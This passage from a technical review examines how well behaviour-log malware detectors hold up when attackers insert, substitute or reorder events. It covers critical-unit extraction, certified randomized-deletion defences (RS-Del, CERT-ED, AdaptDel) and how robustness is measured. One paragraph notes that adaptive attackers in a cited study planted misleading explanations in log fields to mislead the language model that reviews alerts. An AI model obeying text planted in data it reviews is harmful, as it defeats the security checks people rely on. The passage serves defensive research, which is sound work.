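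Filling in the table takes n × m steps per unit. The detector only has to check whether the whole unit is present, and it can do this in at most m steps by scanning the sequence once for the unit's first event, then for its second event later in the sequence, and so on.

The description doesn't specify how the detector handles a unit that occurs many times. A program that reads a thousand files repeats the same unit a thousand times, and that repetition may be the most suspicious thing about it. If the detector keeps only one match per unit, it loses this evidence.

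### Why insertion cannot remove a unit

Suppose a sequence y contains the unit u = (u₁, …, uₙ) at positions p₁ < p₂ < … < pₙ. An attacker produces y′ by inserting any number of events anywhere in y. Let φ(p) be the position in y′ of the event at position p in y. Insertion can move events later but cannot change their order, so φ(p₁) < φ(p₂) < … < φ(pₙ). The events at these positions are still u₁, …, uₙ. Therefore y′ contains u, the LCS length is still n, and the detector still finds the unit.

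The proof needs no limit on the injection rate. A detector that looked for uninterrupted runs would have no such protection.

Inserting event types that occur in no critical unit does not affect the classifier, because extraction deletes them and the classifier receives the same sequence as it would without the attack. In the example, the extracted sequence is still DBGCHA however many Es the attacker adds.

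However, the proof covers only the units, and insertion can still change the model's verdict. The critical-unit model passes all the extracted events to a neural network, which may weigh malicious units against benign ones, and an attacker can add benign units. Insertion could never suppress an alarm under a simple rule that raised one whenever a sequence contained a unit from a fixed list.

Substituting or reordering events can remove a unit. If an event with a similar function replaces C in the example, the LCS length for DCH falls to 2 and the detector discards the unit. Only BGA remains, so a single substitution removes three events from the classifier's input. Zhan and colleagues expect their model to cope with such replacements, but any embedding that places the new event close to C is applied only after exact matching has discarded the unit. Merging equivalent events before the search,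 as Agrawal and colleagues did with API calls, would help. Swapping C and H would also remove DCH, provided the program still worked in that order. The experiments tested neither substitution nor reordering.

### Classifying the extracted events

The classifier first converts the events into vectors with word2vec, a method originally developed for words. Zhan and colleagues train its skip-gram version on the raw sequences. Skip-gram learns to predict which events occur near a given event c. It assigns an event o the probability:

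p(o | c) = exp(u_o · v_c) / Σ exp(u_w · v_c)

The sum runs over every event type w in the vocabulary. Each type has two vectors, v for when it is the given event and u for when it is a neighbour.

The network then works on two levels. On the lower level, a transformer encoder processes the events of one unit and lets each attend to the others. Its last layer outputs one vector per event, h₁ to h_J for a unit of J events, and these vectors together represent the unit.

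At the upper level, the model concatenates each event's word2vec vector with the representation of its unit. Further encoder blocks process these vectors across the whole extracted sequence. A pooling layer condenses the result, and a small feed-forward network outputs the probabilities of normal and abnormal behaviour.

In DBGCHA, the two units interleave, with B and G between D and C. The lower level still processes D, C and H together, and their joint vectors carry that connection to the upper level. The same event can therefore have different meanings in different units. The design assigns each event to one unit, but the paper does not explain what happens to an event such as D when a sequence contains both DCH and DF.

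### Split units and spurious ones

The proof about insertion applies to a whole sequence, but the detector scores windows of fixed length. Suppose the window holds eight events and the attacker inserts three X events after D, an injection rate of 37.5 per cent. The log becomes DXXXEBGECHA. Its first eight events, DXXXEBGE, contain none of the three units, so extraction returns an empty sequence. The whole log still contains DCH and BGA, but the next window starts at C, so it lacks the D of DCH and the B and G of BGA.

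Sliding windows would recover BGA here, because it spans six positions. DCH now spans ten, so it cannot fit in a window of eight events. Searching the whole log for units before cutting it into windows would avoid the problem.

It is unclear whether the published experiments tested this. Zhan and colleagues cut the logs into fixed-window sequences and then inserted events into the malicious ones, but they do not mention cutting the longer sequences again. If the detector received them whole, the attack never split a unit, and the results may overstate how well a tool that cuts windows from a running log would perform.

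Ignoring gaps also lets the detector find units the program never performed. In the example, one F inserted anywhere after D completes the unit DF. The classifier then receives an extra event and a unit whose two events may be unrelated. If DF is typical of benign programs, this would help the attacker.

Such matches also happen by chance. Suppose a vocabulary has 50 equally common event types and events occur independently. A sequence of 100 events then has a 32 per cent chance of containing a particular unit of three events, with any gaps between them. With 140 events, the length after a 40 per cent insertion, the chance is 53 per cent. The chance that the same three events appear in an uninterrupted run within 100 events is below 0.1 per cent. Real events are neither equally common nor independent, and units made of common events will match by chance even more often.

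The method selects candidates as uninterrupted runs of events, but extraction also matches them with gaps, where other events fall in between. A three-event run that occurs almost only in malware may therefore match many benign logs that contain the same events spread apart. Scoring each candidate with the rule used in extraction would reveal this before the unit entered the list. Limiting the gap size would reduce chance matches, but an attacker could then break up a unit by inserting enough events into it, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

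### Results on Android logs

On the 2019 Android logs from AndroCT, the critical-unit model reached an F1 of 0.983 without insertions and 0.923 at a 40 per cent injection rate. The last two columns of the table are derived from the published recall and precision.

| Injection rate | Recall | Precision | F1 | Missed per 1,000 malicious sequences | False alarms per 1,000 malicious sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
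| 0% | 0.968 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 32 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.935 | 0.971 | 0.953 | 65 | 28 |
| 25% | 0.954 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 46 | 57 |
| 30% | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.945 | 89 | 16 |
| 35% | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.935 | 68 | 62 |
| 40% | 0.902 | 0.944 | 0.923 | 98 | 54 |

At 40 per cent, the model missed 98 of every 1,000 malicious sequences, while the undefended LSTM missed 393. The model did slightly worse than the LSTM on unaltered logs, missing 32 per 1,000 compared with eight.

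The number of false alarms is harder to explain, because it should not depend on the injection rate but ranges from 1 to 62. From 20 per cent upwards, false alarms rise whenever misses fall, and vice versa. Retraining the model for each injection rate would produce this pattern, as would a shift in its alarm threshold between runs. A defender has to choose one setting without knowing the injection rate in advance, so it would be optimistic to expect both the near-perfect precision in the first row and the recall in the last.

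Zhan and colleagues report no repeated runs or error ranges. Recall varies by two to four points from one row to the next, so a difference of about one point in F1 between two models may be due to chance. All the insertions were generated without using information about the critical units, so the results do not measure robustness to an adaptive attack.

### What the ablations show

Zhan and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a model to see how much it contributed. They removed the unit representations from their classifier but kept the extraction step. They also put the extraction step in front of the undefended models. The table gives the F1 scores and those of GuardOL, a classifier that only counts events.

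| Model | 5% injection | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.961 | 0.883 | 0.753 |
| LSTM after extraction | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.870 |
| Transformer | 0.968 | 0.901 | 0.822 |
| Transformer after extraction | 0.968 | 0.947 | 0.892 |
| GuardOL | 0.933 | 0.922 | 0.911 |
| Critical-unit model without unit features | not reported | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| Full critical-unit model | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.923 |

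Extraction alone raised the LSTM's F1 at 40 per cent by 11.7 points, from 0.753 to 0.870. The transformer gained 7.0 points, the convolutional network 5.5 (from 0.774 to 0.829) and the autoencoder 4.0 (from 0.755 to 0.795). Gains this large in four different designs are good evidence that the filter itself accounts for much of the improvement.

Extraction also caused more false alarms. At 40 per cent, the LSTM's recall rose from 0.607 to 0.813, but its precision fell from 0.990 to 0.936, so it raised about 56 false alarms per 1,000 malicious sequences instead of six. At 5 per cent, the loss of precision cancelled out the gain in recall, so the LSTM's F1 did not change. The transformer and the convolutional network lost similar amounts of precision. One likely reason is that extraction removes context that shows a program is benign but keeps chance matches, which make its log look like a collection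 of suspicious units.

The published results for models with added extraction start at an injection rate of 5 per cent, so the effect of extraction on unaltered logs is unknown. If the LSTM with extraction kept a recall of about 0.99 and a precision of 0.936 on those logs, its F1 would be about 0.96 instead of 0.987.

Removing the unit features reduced performance by 3.1 points at an injection rate of 20 per cent and by 0.8 points at 40 per cent. If these features were the main source of robustness, the loss should grow with attack strength, but it shrank. At 40 per cent, the features improved recall from 0.876 to 0.902 but reduced precision from 0.956 to 0.944.

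Even the 3.1 points are doubtful. Without unit features, the critical-unit model is essentially a transformer that reads extracted events. It scored 0.922 at 20 per cent, but the baseline transformer with the same extraction step scored 0.947. The full model beats that baseline by only 0.6 points at 20 per cent and 3.1 points at 40 per cent, so the pattern reverses. The two transformers may differ in size, input encoding or training, and these differences seem to matter about as much as the unit features.

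### Selecting events or modelling their order

GuardOL helps separate the benefit of choosing informative events from the benefit of modelling their order. *Semantics-Based Online Malware Detection* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a detector for system calls. Zhan and colleagues ran the version in the table on the critical events from their own method. This version passes its counts to a small feed-forward network. The original also used the arguments of system calls, for example to group calls that act on the same file, so the adapted version shows little about how well the original would have done.

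At an injection rate of 40 per cent, the full critical-unit model's F1 was 10.1 points higher than the undefended transformer's. GuardOL's was 8.9 points higher, although it had no information about the order of the selected events. GuardOL also scored higher than the LSTM, the transformer and the convolutional network after extraction, all of which could use the order. Most of the gain under heavy insertion therefore appears to come from selecting events.

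Order mattered more when the attack was weaker. The full model led GuardOL by 3.8 points at 5 per cent, 3.1 points at 20 per cent and 1.2 points at 40 per cent. This is plausible because inserted events that belong to critical units survive extraction and disturb the sequence, while GuardOL's counts change more gradually. GuardOL raised about 70 false alarms per 1,000 malicious sequences at both 5 and 40 per cent.

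The comparison is still imperfect. GuardOL uses a different kind of network, and Zhan and colleagues say its counts cover each piece of software, which may mean a whole program instead of one window. If so, GuardOL had more evidence for each decision than the other models. Its events also came from units that the selection step had found as ordered runs, so order affected which events were chosen even though GuardOL itself ignored order.

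A much larger study, which did not test any attacks, suggests that order becomes more important when false alarms have to be very rare. In *System Call-based Detection of Malicious Processes*, Canzanese, Mancoridis and Kam (2015) collected 3.5 million system-call logs from Windows machines and ran more than 55,000 malware samples. When they allowed only one false alarm per 100,000 benign processes, detectors that used only the frequency of single calls caught at most 30 per cent of the malware. Detectors that counted runs of two or three calls did considerably better, and those that preserved the order of the calls outperformed those that ignored it.

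The Android experiments allowed far more false alarms. If the test set contained equal numbers of malicious and benign sequences, the critical-unit model's 54 false alarms per 1,000 at the highest injection rate would be a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent, more than 5,000 times the limit that Canzanese and colleagues set. GuardOL's small disadvantage in F1 could become large at a stricter threshold. However, inserted events break up the uninterrupted runs that worked so well in the Windows study, so that study's results cannot show how much order would help under attack.

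The Windows data also give some support for selection. The best detector there used only 3,500 different runs of three calls, drawn from 244 of the 465 calls that the tool monitored. These runs included every category of system call, and Canzanese and colleagues concluded that no simple, intuitive rule would have identified them. This is a reason to learn the selection from data rather than choose events by hand.

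Two further tests would measure the contributions more directly. Training and testing the same transformer on shuffled extracted events would show how much it relies on their order. Replacing the critical units with random runs of the same lengths would show whether the shapelet score adds anything to the filter.

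## Guarantees against a limited number of edits

Inserting events into a log cannot remove a critical behaviour unit, but it can still change the classifier's verdict. A certified defence comes with a proof that no combination of up to r edits can change the verdict. The largest r for which the proof holds is the certified radius.

Surviving an attack in an experiment is much weaker evidence of robustness than a guarantee. Each attack tries only a tiny fraction of the sequences within the edit budget, and someone may find a better attack later. Huang and colleagues note that researchers broke six of nine accepted defences months before the 2018 machine-learning conference where they were due to appear, and another thirteen defences soon afterwards.

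A certificate guarantees that the verdict stays the same, but the verdict may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test sequences that a detector classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

### Voting on thinned copies

RS-Del (randomized deletion), which Huang and colleagues published in 2023, is a certified defence that can be added to any sequence classifier. It makes many copies of each input, deletes each event in each copy independently with probability p, classifies the copies separately, and takes a vote. Let m be the probability that the classifier labels such a copy malicious. The detector raises an alarm if m reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

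Suppose an attacker inserts r events into a malicious log. A thinned copy loses all r of them with probability p^r. When that happens, what remains is a random thinned copy of the original log, because RS-Del deletes each event independently. The classifier calls such a copy malicious with probability m, as before. In the worst case, it calls every other copy benign. Therefore:

malicious share after r insertions ≥ p^r × m

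With p = 0.9 and m = 0.95, six insertions leave a malicious share of at least 0.531 × 0.95 = 0.505, which is above the threshold. With seven, the bound falls below the threshold, to 0.478 × 0.95 = 0.454, so the proof covers up to six insertions. An attack with seven may still fail, because the model may correctly classify many copies that still contain an inserted event.

The proof does not depend on which events the attacker inserts, where they go or what the attacker knows, so it also covers adaptive attacks. However, each copy keeps only a tenth of the events, and the classifier has to recognise malware from those. A better classifier would not extend the guarantee in this example, because the limit at p = 0.9 is six insertions even if the classifier labels every copy of the original as malicious. Raising p to 0.99 increases the limit to 68 insertions but leaves only one event in a hundred.

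### Substitutions, deletions and moves

The proof for substitutions relies on the thinned copies that the original and altered logs share. If an attacker substitutes r events, a copy of the original omits all r of them with probability p^r. The altered log produces these copies with the same probabilities. At most 1 − m of the original's copies were classified as benign, so at least p^r − (1 − m) of all copies are both shared and classified as malicious.

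The table gives the corresponding bounds for other edits. The last column uses the same p, m and threshold as before.

| What the attacker can do | Malicious share is at least | Edits certified |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | p^r × m | 6 |
| Delete | 1 − (1 − m) / p^r | 21 |
| Substitute | m − 1 + p^r | 5 |
| Any mixture of the three | m − 1 + p^r | 5 |

Deletions are the easiest to certify because every thinned copy of the shortened log is also a possible copy of the original. Substitutions are the worst case, so they determine the general certificate. For a threshold t, the certified radius is:

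r* = ⌊ log(1 + t − m) / log p ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. In the example, a radius of five covers five moved events if the proof treats moves directly. Copies that omit the moved event are the same before and after the move, so q moves have the same bound as q substitutions. Counting each move as two edits gives a weaker guarantee that covers only two moves.

All these bounds require the same deletion probability for every event, in both the original and the altered log. The classifier must also see only the thinned copy. If it also received the length of the full log, for example, it could classify two identical copies differently, and the proof would fail.

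### Sampling and confidence

Calculating m exactly would require classifying every possible thinned copy, and a log of n events has 2^n of them. Huang and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 1,000 thinned copies and take the winning label as the prediction.
2. Classify another 4,000 and count how many get that label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on the label's true share that holds with 95 per cent confidence.
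4. Use this bound in place of m to calculate the certified radius, or abstain if it is below the threshold.

The certificate for each input therefore holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If 95 of 100 copies were classified as malicious, the lower bound would be about 0.90, and the earlier example would certify five insertions instead of six. With 3,800 out of 4,000, the bound is 0.944 and the radius stays at six. Requiring greater confidence can have very little effect on the radius. When all 4,000 copies agree and p = 0.995, the general radius is 137 at both 95 and 99.9 per cent confidence.

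### Results on program files

The malware experiments in RS-Del use MalConv, a convolutional network that classifies Windows executable files from their raw bytes, not from behaviour logs. The Sleipnir2 dataset combines malware from a public repository with programs from a clean Windows installation, and the VTFeed dataset comes from the file-scanning service VirusTotal.

| Dataset | p | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius, bytes | Radius as share of file size |
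|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | no defence | 98.9% | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.90 | 97.1% | 6 | 0.002% |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.99 | 98.1% | 68 | 0.026% |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.995 | 96.5% | 137 | 0.056% |
| Sleipnir2 | 0.999 | 83.7% | 688 | 0.227% |
| VTFeed | no defence | 98.9% | – | – |
| VTFeed | 0.97 | 92.1% | 22 | 0.005% |
| VTFeed | 0.99 | 86.9% | 68 | 0.012% |

The main result is a certified accuracy of 91 per cent at a radius of 128 bytes, on Sleipnir2 with p = 0.995. The median radius of 137 equals the radius that 4,000 unanimous votes would give, so p, rather than the classifier, limits the guarantee for a typical file.

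The harm to a defender is greater than the accuracy figures suggest. At p = 0.995, accuracy on Sleipnir2 fell by only 2.4 points, but the share of malware missed rose from 1.8 to about 7 per cent, with false positives held at 0.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues say accuracy on VTFeed fell by no more than 7 per cent, but their table shows a drop of 12 points at p = 0.99.

Lowering the threshold t increases the radius for malicious files and reduces it for benign ones, which suits a defender concerned mainly with evasion. With t = 0.05, the median radius in Sleipnir2 rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 bytes for benign ones. The share of malware missed hardly changed. Huang and colleagues also adjusted the threshold that MalConv applies to each copy, to keep false positives at 0.5 per cent.

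Many published attacks make far more changes than these radii cover. Two attacks that edit file headers changed medians of 17 and 58 bytes, but each evaded the undefended model on at most 1 per cent of files. The more successful attacks changed medians of at least 17,000 bytes.

One attack, which adds material from benign files, changed a median of 2.1 million bytes. At p = 0.97, where the certified radius is at most 22 bytes, RS-Del cut this attack's success rate from 99.2 to 54.1 per cent on Sleipnir2, but raised it from 76.2 to 100 per cent on VTFeed. Random deletion does not reverse dilution, because it removes original and added material at the same rate, so on average the added material makes up the same share of each copy as of the whole file.

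### Later certificates for text

Much of the later work on edit-distance certificates concerns text. Its inputs are often a few hundred words long, closer to a window of events than to a program file. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended randomized deletion to more than two classes, which a detector would need to certify the family of a malware sample. If m₁ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the votes and m₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the certified radius is:

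r* = ⌊ log((2 + m₂ − m₁) / 2) / log p ⌋

The experiments used RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer, on five datasets.

| Task | Average words | p | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median certified radius, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 0.80 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 0.90 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 0.90 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 0.90 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
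| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 0.95 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The film reviews and spam messages have almost the same length and deletion rate, but the median radius for spam is three times as large. A single word can determine whether a review is favourable, and most thinned copies lose that word, while evidence of spam tends to be spread throughout the message.

A defence with a stronger guarantee can still do worse in a particular test. RanMASK, an earlier method that masks words instead of deleting them, is certified only against substitutions, so a single inserted word voids its guarantee. Yet when an attack inserted words into film reviews, accuracy was 81.9 per cent with RanMASK and 71.1 per cent with CERT-ED. The comparison may be unfair to CERT-ED, which runs about three times faster, so the attack could make more queries within the time limit.

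The best deletion rate depends on the length of the input, since a rate that leaves enough words in a long article may leave almost none in a short one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with the length n:

p(n) = max(p_min, 1 − k/n)

When the deletion rate is above its minimum, p_min, each copy keeps about k words, however long the text is. With k = 20 and p_min = 0.9, the rate is 0.9 for a text of 200 words and 0.98 for one of 1,000 words. A fixed rate of 0.98 could allow certification against up to 34 edits, compared with six at 0.9.

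A variable deletion rate complicates the proof because an insertion lengthens the input and so changes the rate for every word. The AdaptDel proof groups the copies by how many original words they retain and calculates how each group's probability changes. It then assumes that the votes for the winning class lie in the groups whose probability falls most.

On four text datasets, AdaptDel and a tuned version increased the mean certified radius by more than 50 per cent on average, while accuracy was at most 2 per cent lower than with earlier certified methods. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each edit in the radius corresponds to six or seven orders of magnitude, so a gain of 30 orders represents only four or five more edits.

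Two other approaches avoid random deletion, but both have serious limitations. Rocamora and colleagues certify convolutional classifiers by bounding how fast their output can change. Huang and colleagues describe this method as having much lower accuracy and much smaller guarantees. Text-CRS certifies some changes to word order and to the vectors that represent words, but according to the calculation in CERT-ED, its certified edit distance is zero for any text longer than two words.

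### What would change for behaviour logs

According to the RS-Del paper, the method is incompatible with detectors that run a program, because an incomplete file generally cannot run. The paper also suggests certifying classifiers of call sequences as future work. The two statements are compatible if the defender runs the complete program and then deletes events from the recorded log. The certificate would cover a limited number of changes to the log, not to the program. One small change inside a loop of the program could add thousands of events to the log and exceed any of the radii above.

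Longer logs do not by themselves make it easier to certify a given injection rate. Certifying r insertions requires p^r ≥ t, even if the original vote is unanimous. For a long log with injection rate ρ, each copy can therefore keep at most about ln(1/t) / ρ original events on average, and this limit does not grow with the log's length.

| Injection rate to certify | Original events per copy, t = 0.5 | Original events per copy, t = 0.05 |
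|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 300 |
| 5% | 14 | 60 |
| 10% | 7 | 30 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 7.5 |

To certify the 40 per cent rate that Zhan and colleagues tested, a classifier would therefore have to recognise malware almost always from about two randomly chosen events, or from seven or eight with the lower threshold. Rates of around 1 per cent are much more realistic. The byte experiments avoided this difficulty because the files were so large that, at p = 0.995, each copy of a typical file still contained about 1,200 bytes.

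Random deletion works poorly on short windows. At p = 0.9, each copy of a ten-event window keeps one event on average, and 35 per cent of the copies are empty. An insertion also pushes an event out of a full window, so the bound for substitutions applies. The worked example would then certify five insertions instead of six. If the windows don't overlap, enough insertions can replace all of a later window's contents. Voting on copies of the whole log or session would be safer.

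The method also works badly when the evidence of an attack is brief. At p = 0.9, a single event that the classifier depends on survives in only a tenth of the copies. The event would have to occur seven times to appear in a majority of copies, and 29 times to appear in 95 per cent of them. This is a problem for logs such as Blue Gene/L, where single events reveal most anomalies. Malware that repeats the same activity on thousands of files would be easier to recognise after thinning.

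Random deletion preserves the order of the surviving events, but not which events were next to each other. At p = 0.9, neighbouring events in a copy were on average ten positions apart in the original log, and a given group of three events survives intact in only one of every 1,000 copies on average. A classifier that relies on short runs of events would have to learn to use other evidence by training on thinned logs. The proof also applies to a next-event detector if it gives one verdict per copy. But deleting events makes the next one harder to predict, so false alarms would probably increase even after retraining.

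Many log detectors also use the time between events. An insertion can delay everything after it, so deleting the inserted event would not restore the original times. The proof therefore holds only if the classifier ignores timing or the defender has a separate bound on how much the times can change.

The size of the vocabulary doesn't affect the RS-Del bound, but a small vocabulary can let a defender test every sequence that a few insertions could produce. With the 29 event types that Du and colleagues found in the HDFS log, two insertions can turn a ten-event sequence into only about 52,000 different ones. Testing all of them would give an exact guarantee without deleting any events. Three insertions would require more than six million tests, so this approach works only for very few insertions. Huang and colleagues calculate that an exhaustive check of 128 byte edits would need more than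 10³⁰⁸ queries.

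## How robustness is measured

A certificate gives a lower bound on a detector's robustness, and an attack gives an upper bound. Let R(b) be the share of malicious sequences that the detector flags in every feasible version within b edits. Then:

certified recall at radius b ≤ R(b) ≤ recall under any one attack with budget b

Certified recall is the share of malicious sequences that the detector flags with a certified radius of at least b. It cannot exceed R(b) because the proof covers infeasible versions of a sequence as well as feasible ones, while any one attack tries only some of the feasible versions. Recall under attack is an upper bound only if the attack produces feasible sequences. The certified results described above come from program files and text, so researchers have mostly measured the upper bound for behaviour logs.

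### What each measure leaves out

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign sequences of 50 events each. A detector flags 950 of the malicious sequences and 20 of the benign ones. An attack can insert up to five events into each sequence, an injection rate of 10 per cent. It gets 250 of the 950 flagged malicious sequences past the detector, using three events on average. A proof shows that no five edits can change the detector's verdict on 600 of the malicious and 900 of the benign sequences. With a stricter threshold that flags only one benign sequence, the detector would catch 900 malicious sequences before the attack and 550 after it.

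| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at 10% injection | 0.81, down from 0.96 | Whether the errors are missed malware or false alarms |
| Recall at 10% injection | 0.70, down from 0.95 | False alarms |
| Attack success rate | 26% (250 of 950) | False alarms and the 50 sequences missed without an attack |
| Average size of a successful change | 3 events | The sequences on which the attack failed |
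| Certified accuracy at radius 5 | 75% | Differences between the classes, and larger changes |
| Recall with one false alarm per 1,000 benign sequences | 0.55, down from 0.90 | Performance at other thresholds |

R(5) for this detector lies between 0.60 and 0.70, the certified recall and the recall under attack.

F1 understates the loss of recall under attack. If R is recall and φ is the number of false alarms per malicious sequence, then F1 = 2R / (R + 1 + φ). With no false alarms, a fall in recall from 1.00 to 0.90 lowers F1 only from 1.00 to 0.947. In the Android experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the critical-unit model's F1 fell by six points at an injection rate of 40 per cent, while the number of malicious sequences it missed tripled.

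F1 also measures performance at only one threshold. Xiao and colleagues tested a simple classifier of event counts on HDFS, first with a random split and then with a split that kept sessions with identical counts together. F1 fell from 0.989 to 0.934, but average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, fell from 0.991 to 0.867. An operator who needed a different threshold could therefore see a much larger drop in performance than the drop in F1.

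Accuracy is an even less reliable measure when attacks are rare. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) states that a score of 100 per cent on mostly normal data can hide a complete failure to detect attacks. It also reports that LogBERT, a transformer trained on normal logs, began to detect attacks only when they made up at least 80 per cent of the test samples. With a fixed threshold, recall should not depend on that proportion, so the threshold or the kind of sample probably changed between tests.

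The attack success rate, or evasion rate, can make a poor detector look robust. *SAGE-5GC* (Manca, Scano and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on control messages in the core of a 5G telephone network. These are single network packets rather than behaviour logs, but the same problem applies. COPOD, a statistical detector, had an evasion rate of 0 per cent against every attack, but it caught only 53 per cent of the unaltered attacks, and nearly half of its alarms were false. The evasion rate presumably covers only the attacks that COPOD caught before they were altered. An ensemble with an F1 of 0.999 on unaltered data had an evasion rate of 100 per cent.

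If a defence stops every evasion that needs four or five events but none that need fewer, the average size of a successful change falls as if the detector had become less robust, although it has improved. A curve of recall against the edit budget avoids this problem, provided that the attacker may use any number of edits up to the limit.

Certified accuracy includes benign sequences, which an attacker trying to evade detection has no reason to alter. In the example, the certified accuracy of 75 per cent is the average of 60 per cent for malware and 90 per cent for benign programs. Certified recall covers only malicious sequences, but a detector that flags everything has a certified recall of 100 per cent at any radius, so certified recall should be reported with the false-positive rate.

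### Recall within a false-alarm budget

Analysts can investigate only a limited number of alerts, so some researchers fix that number and measure how many attacks the detector finds within it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates the infrastructure of a very large company, with 35 log sources and about 415,000 events a day. Its main measure is the share of attacks found before false positives exceed ten a day, or about one for every 41,500 events.

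One of the detectors was a simple next-event model that flagged any event unlikely to follow the previous two. At its own threshold, it found 58 per cent of the attacks but raised 14,000 false alarms a day, about one for every 30 events. Within the budget of ten false alarms a day, it found 4 per cent. A set of fixed rules found 73 per cent at its own threshold and 1 per cent within a budget of 100 false alarms a day. The best system combined weak signals about linked accounts and machines, and found 71 per cent within the budget of ten.

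Recall within a fixed budget of false alarms depends on the size of the organisation. When Canale made the simulated fleet ten times larger, recall halved, because the same ten false alarms had to cover far more activity. The measure also uses the best threshold for the test data, which can be found only with labels that an operator does not have. Canale therefore also set thresholds on three simulated worlds and tested them on seven others, and combining signals still outperformed tuned rules. On real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, however, the systems found the activity of a red team (people hired to act as intruders) within the budget only once.

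Other researchers express the budget as a rate. Ndichu and colleagues allowed their NLLog detector a false-positive rate of up to 2 per cent on Blue Gene/L, where it reached a recall of 99.7 per cent. The test data contained 8,536 normal windows, so this budget permitted about 170 false alarms. At its usual threshold, NLLog raised about five false alarms and caught 95.9 per cent of the anomalies. Allowing about 165 more false alarms therefore raised recall by less than four percentage points.

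Xiao and colleagues instead limit the share of windows that analysts review. Recall under such a limit is hard to interpret without the highest value that the limit allows. About 10.1 per cent of the Blue Gene/L windows are anomalous, so even a perfect ranking could find only 9.9 per cent of the anomalies in the top 1 per cent of windows. A classifier trained on HDFS and applied to Blue Gene/L found 4.4 per cent of the anomalies there, which means that nearly 45 per cent of the reviewed windows were anomalous.

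The test set must also be large enough to check the false-alarm budget. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign sequences, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a tool that scored 415,000 sequences a day would raise more than 1,200 false alarms daily.

None of these budget results measures how well a detector handles altered event sequences. Canale tested adaptive attackers, but they placed misleading explanations in log fields to target the language model that reviews alerts. Xiao and colleagues leave adversarial tests to future work. The padding experiment by Ndichu and colleagues comes closest because it reports recall under attack together with the false-positive rate, but the attacker had no feedback from the detector.

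### Testing with feedback from the detector

In *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning Cyber Defenses Using Log Data*, Steverson, Mullin and Ahiskali (2020) presented an early framework for testing log-based defences. They trained a transformer on one day of the Los Alamos authentication logs to predict each word of a log line from the words before it. The sum of its prediction losses was the line's anomaly score. The attacker could submit lines and see their scores, but not the model's weights or training data. The attacker also had a small, scrambled sample from another day that showed the basic format, and aimed to train a second network to write lines with low anomaly scores.

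One study measured robustness by the AUC for telling real lines from generated ones. The AUC started above 0.99 for every detector and fell to 0.165 for the standard one, which means this detector usually rated generated lines as more normal than real ones. The study then varied dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units during training.

| Dropout | AUC, real against generated lines | AUC, red-team activity without an attack on the detector |
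|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.165 | 0.991 |
| 30% | 0.329 | 0.992 |
| 50% | 0.277 | 0.990 |
| 70% | 0.422 | 0.987 |
| 90% | 0.680 | 0.933 |

Only the detector with 90 per cent dropout still did better than guessing, and it was also the worst at finding real red-team activity. Steverson and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. They trained only one generator against each detector, so small differences, such as the dip at 50 per cent, may be due to chance.

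The experiment shows that an attacker can learn from feedback alone to generate log lines with low anomaly scores. It does not show that malicious activity would evade detection, because the generated lines did not have to record an attack, and a line describing an ordinary login should score low. There was also no original malicious sequence to measure changes against. The reported settings imply tens of millions of score requests, which is realistic with a stolen copy of the detector but much less so on a live system.

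The 2026 evaluation by Manca and colleagues starts from real attacks and allows only changes that preserve the attack and comply with the network protocol. Random changes evaded none of the four ensemble detectors. Changes optimised with feedback from the detector evaded them in at least 98.4 per cent of cases when the data were not rescaled to reduce the influence of extreme values. With rescaling, the rate ranged from 48.7 to 100 per cent.

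The comparison overstates the benefit of feedback somewhat, because the random attack had one attempt per packet and the optimised attacks had up to 100. But the random attack failed on all 1,085 malicious packets in the test set, so its chance of success per attempt was probably below 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 100 random attempts would have succeeded on at most about a quarter of the packets, so feedback must account for much of the difference.

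Results also depended on the optimiser. Against one detector with rescaled data, attacks using one optimiser succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time and attacks using the other 1.3 per cent, so a test with only the second would have made that detector look robust. Manca and colleagues chose the changeable fields by hand and did not replay the altered traffic on a network, so they have argued, but not shown, that the changes are feasible.

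### From a small F1 loss to a claim of robustness

Zhan and colleagues conclude that their critical-unit model is robust because its F1 fell only from 0.983 to 0.923 under random insertion. The conclusion depends on several premises:

1. The random insertions do about as much harm as those that a capable attacker would choose.
2. Knowing about the defence would not help the attacker much.
3. The benign sequences and the alarm threshold stayed the same, so the fall in F1 measures evasion.
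4. Working programs could produce the altered sequences, and attackers would not insert more than 40 per cent.

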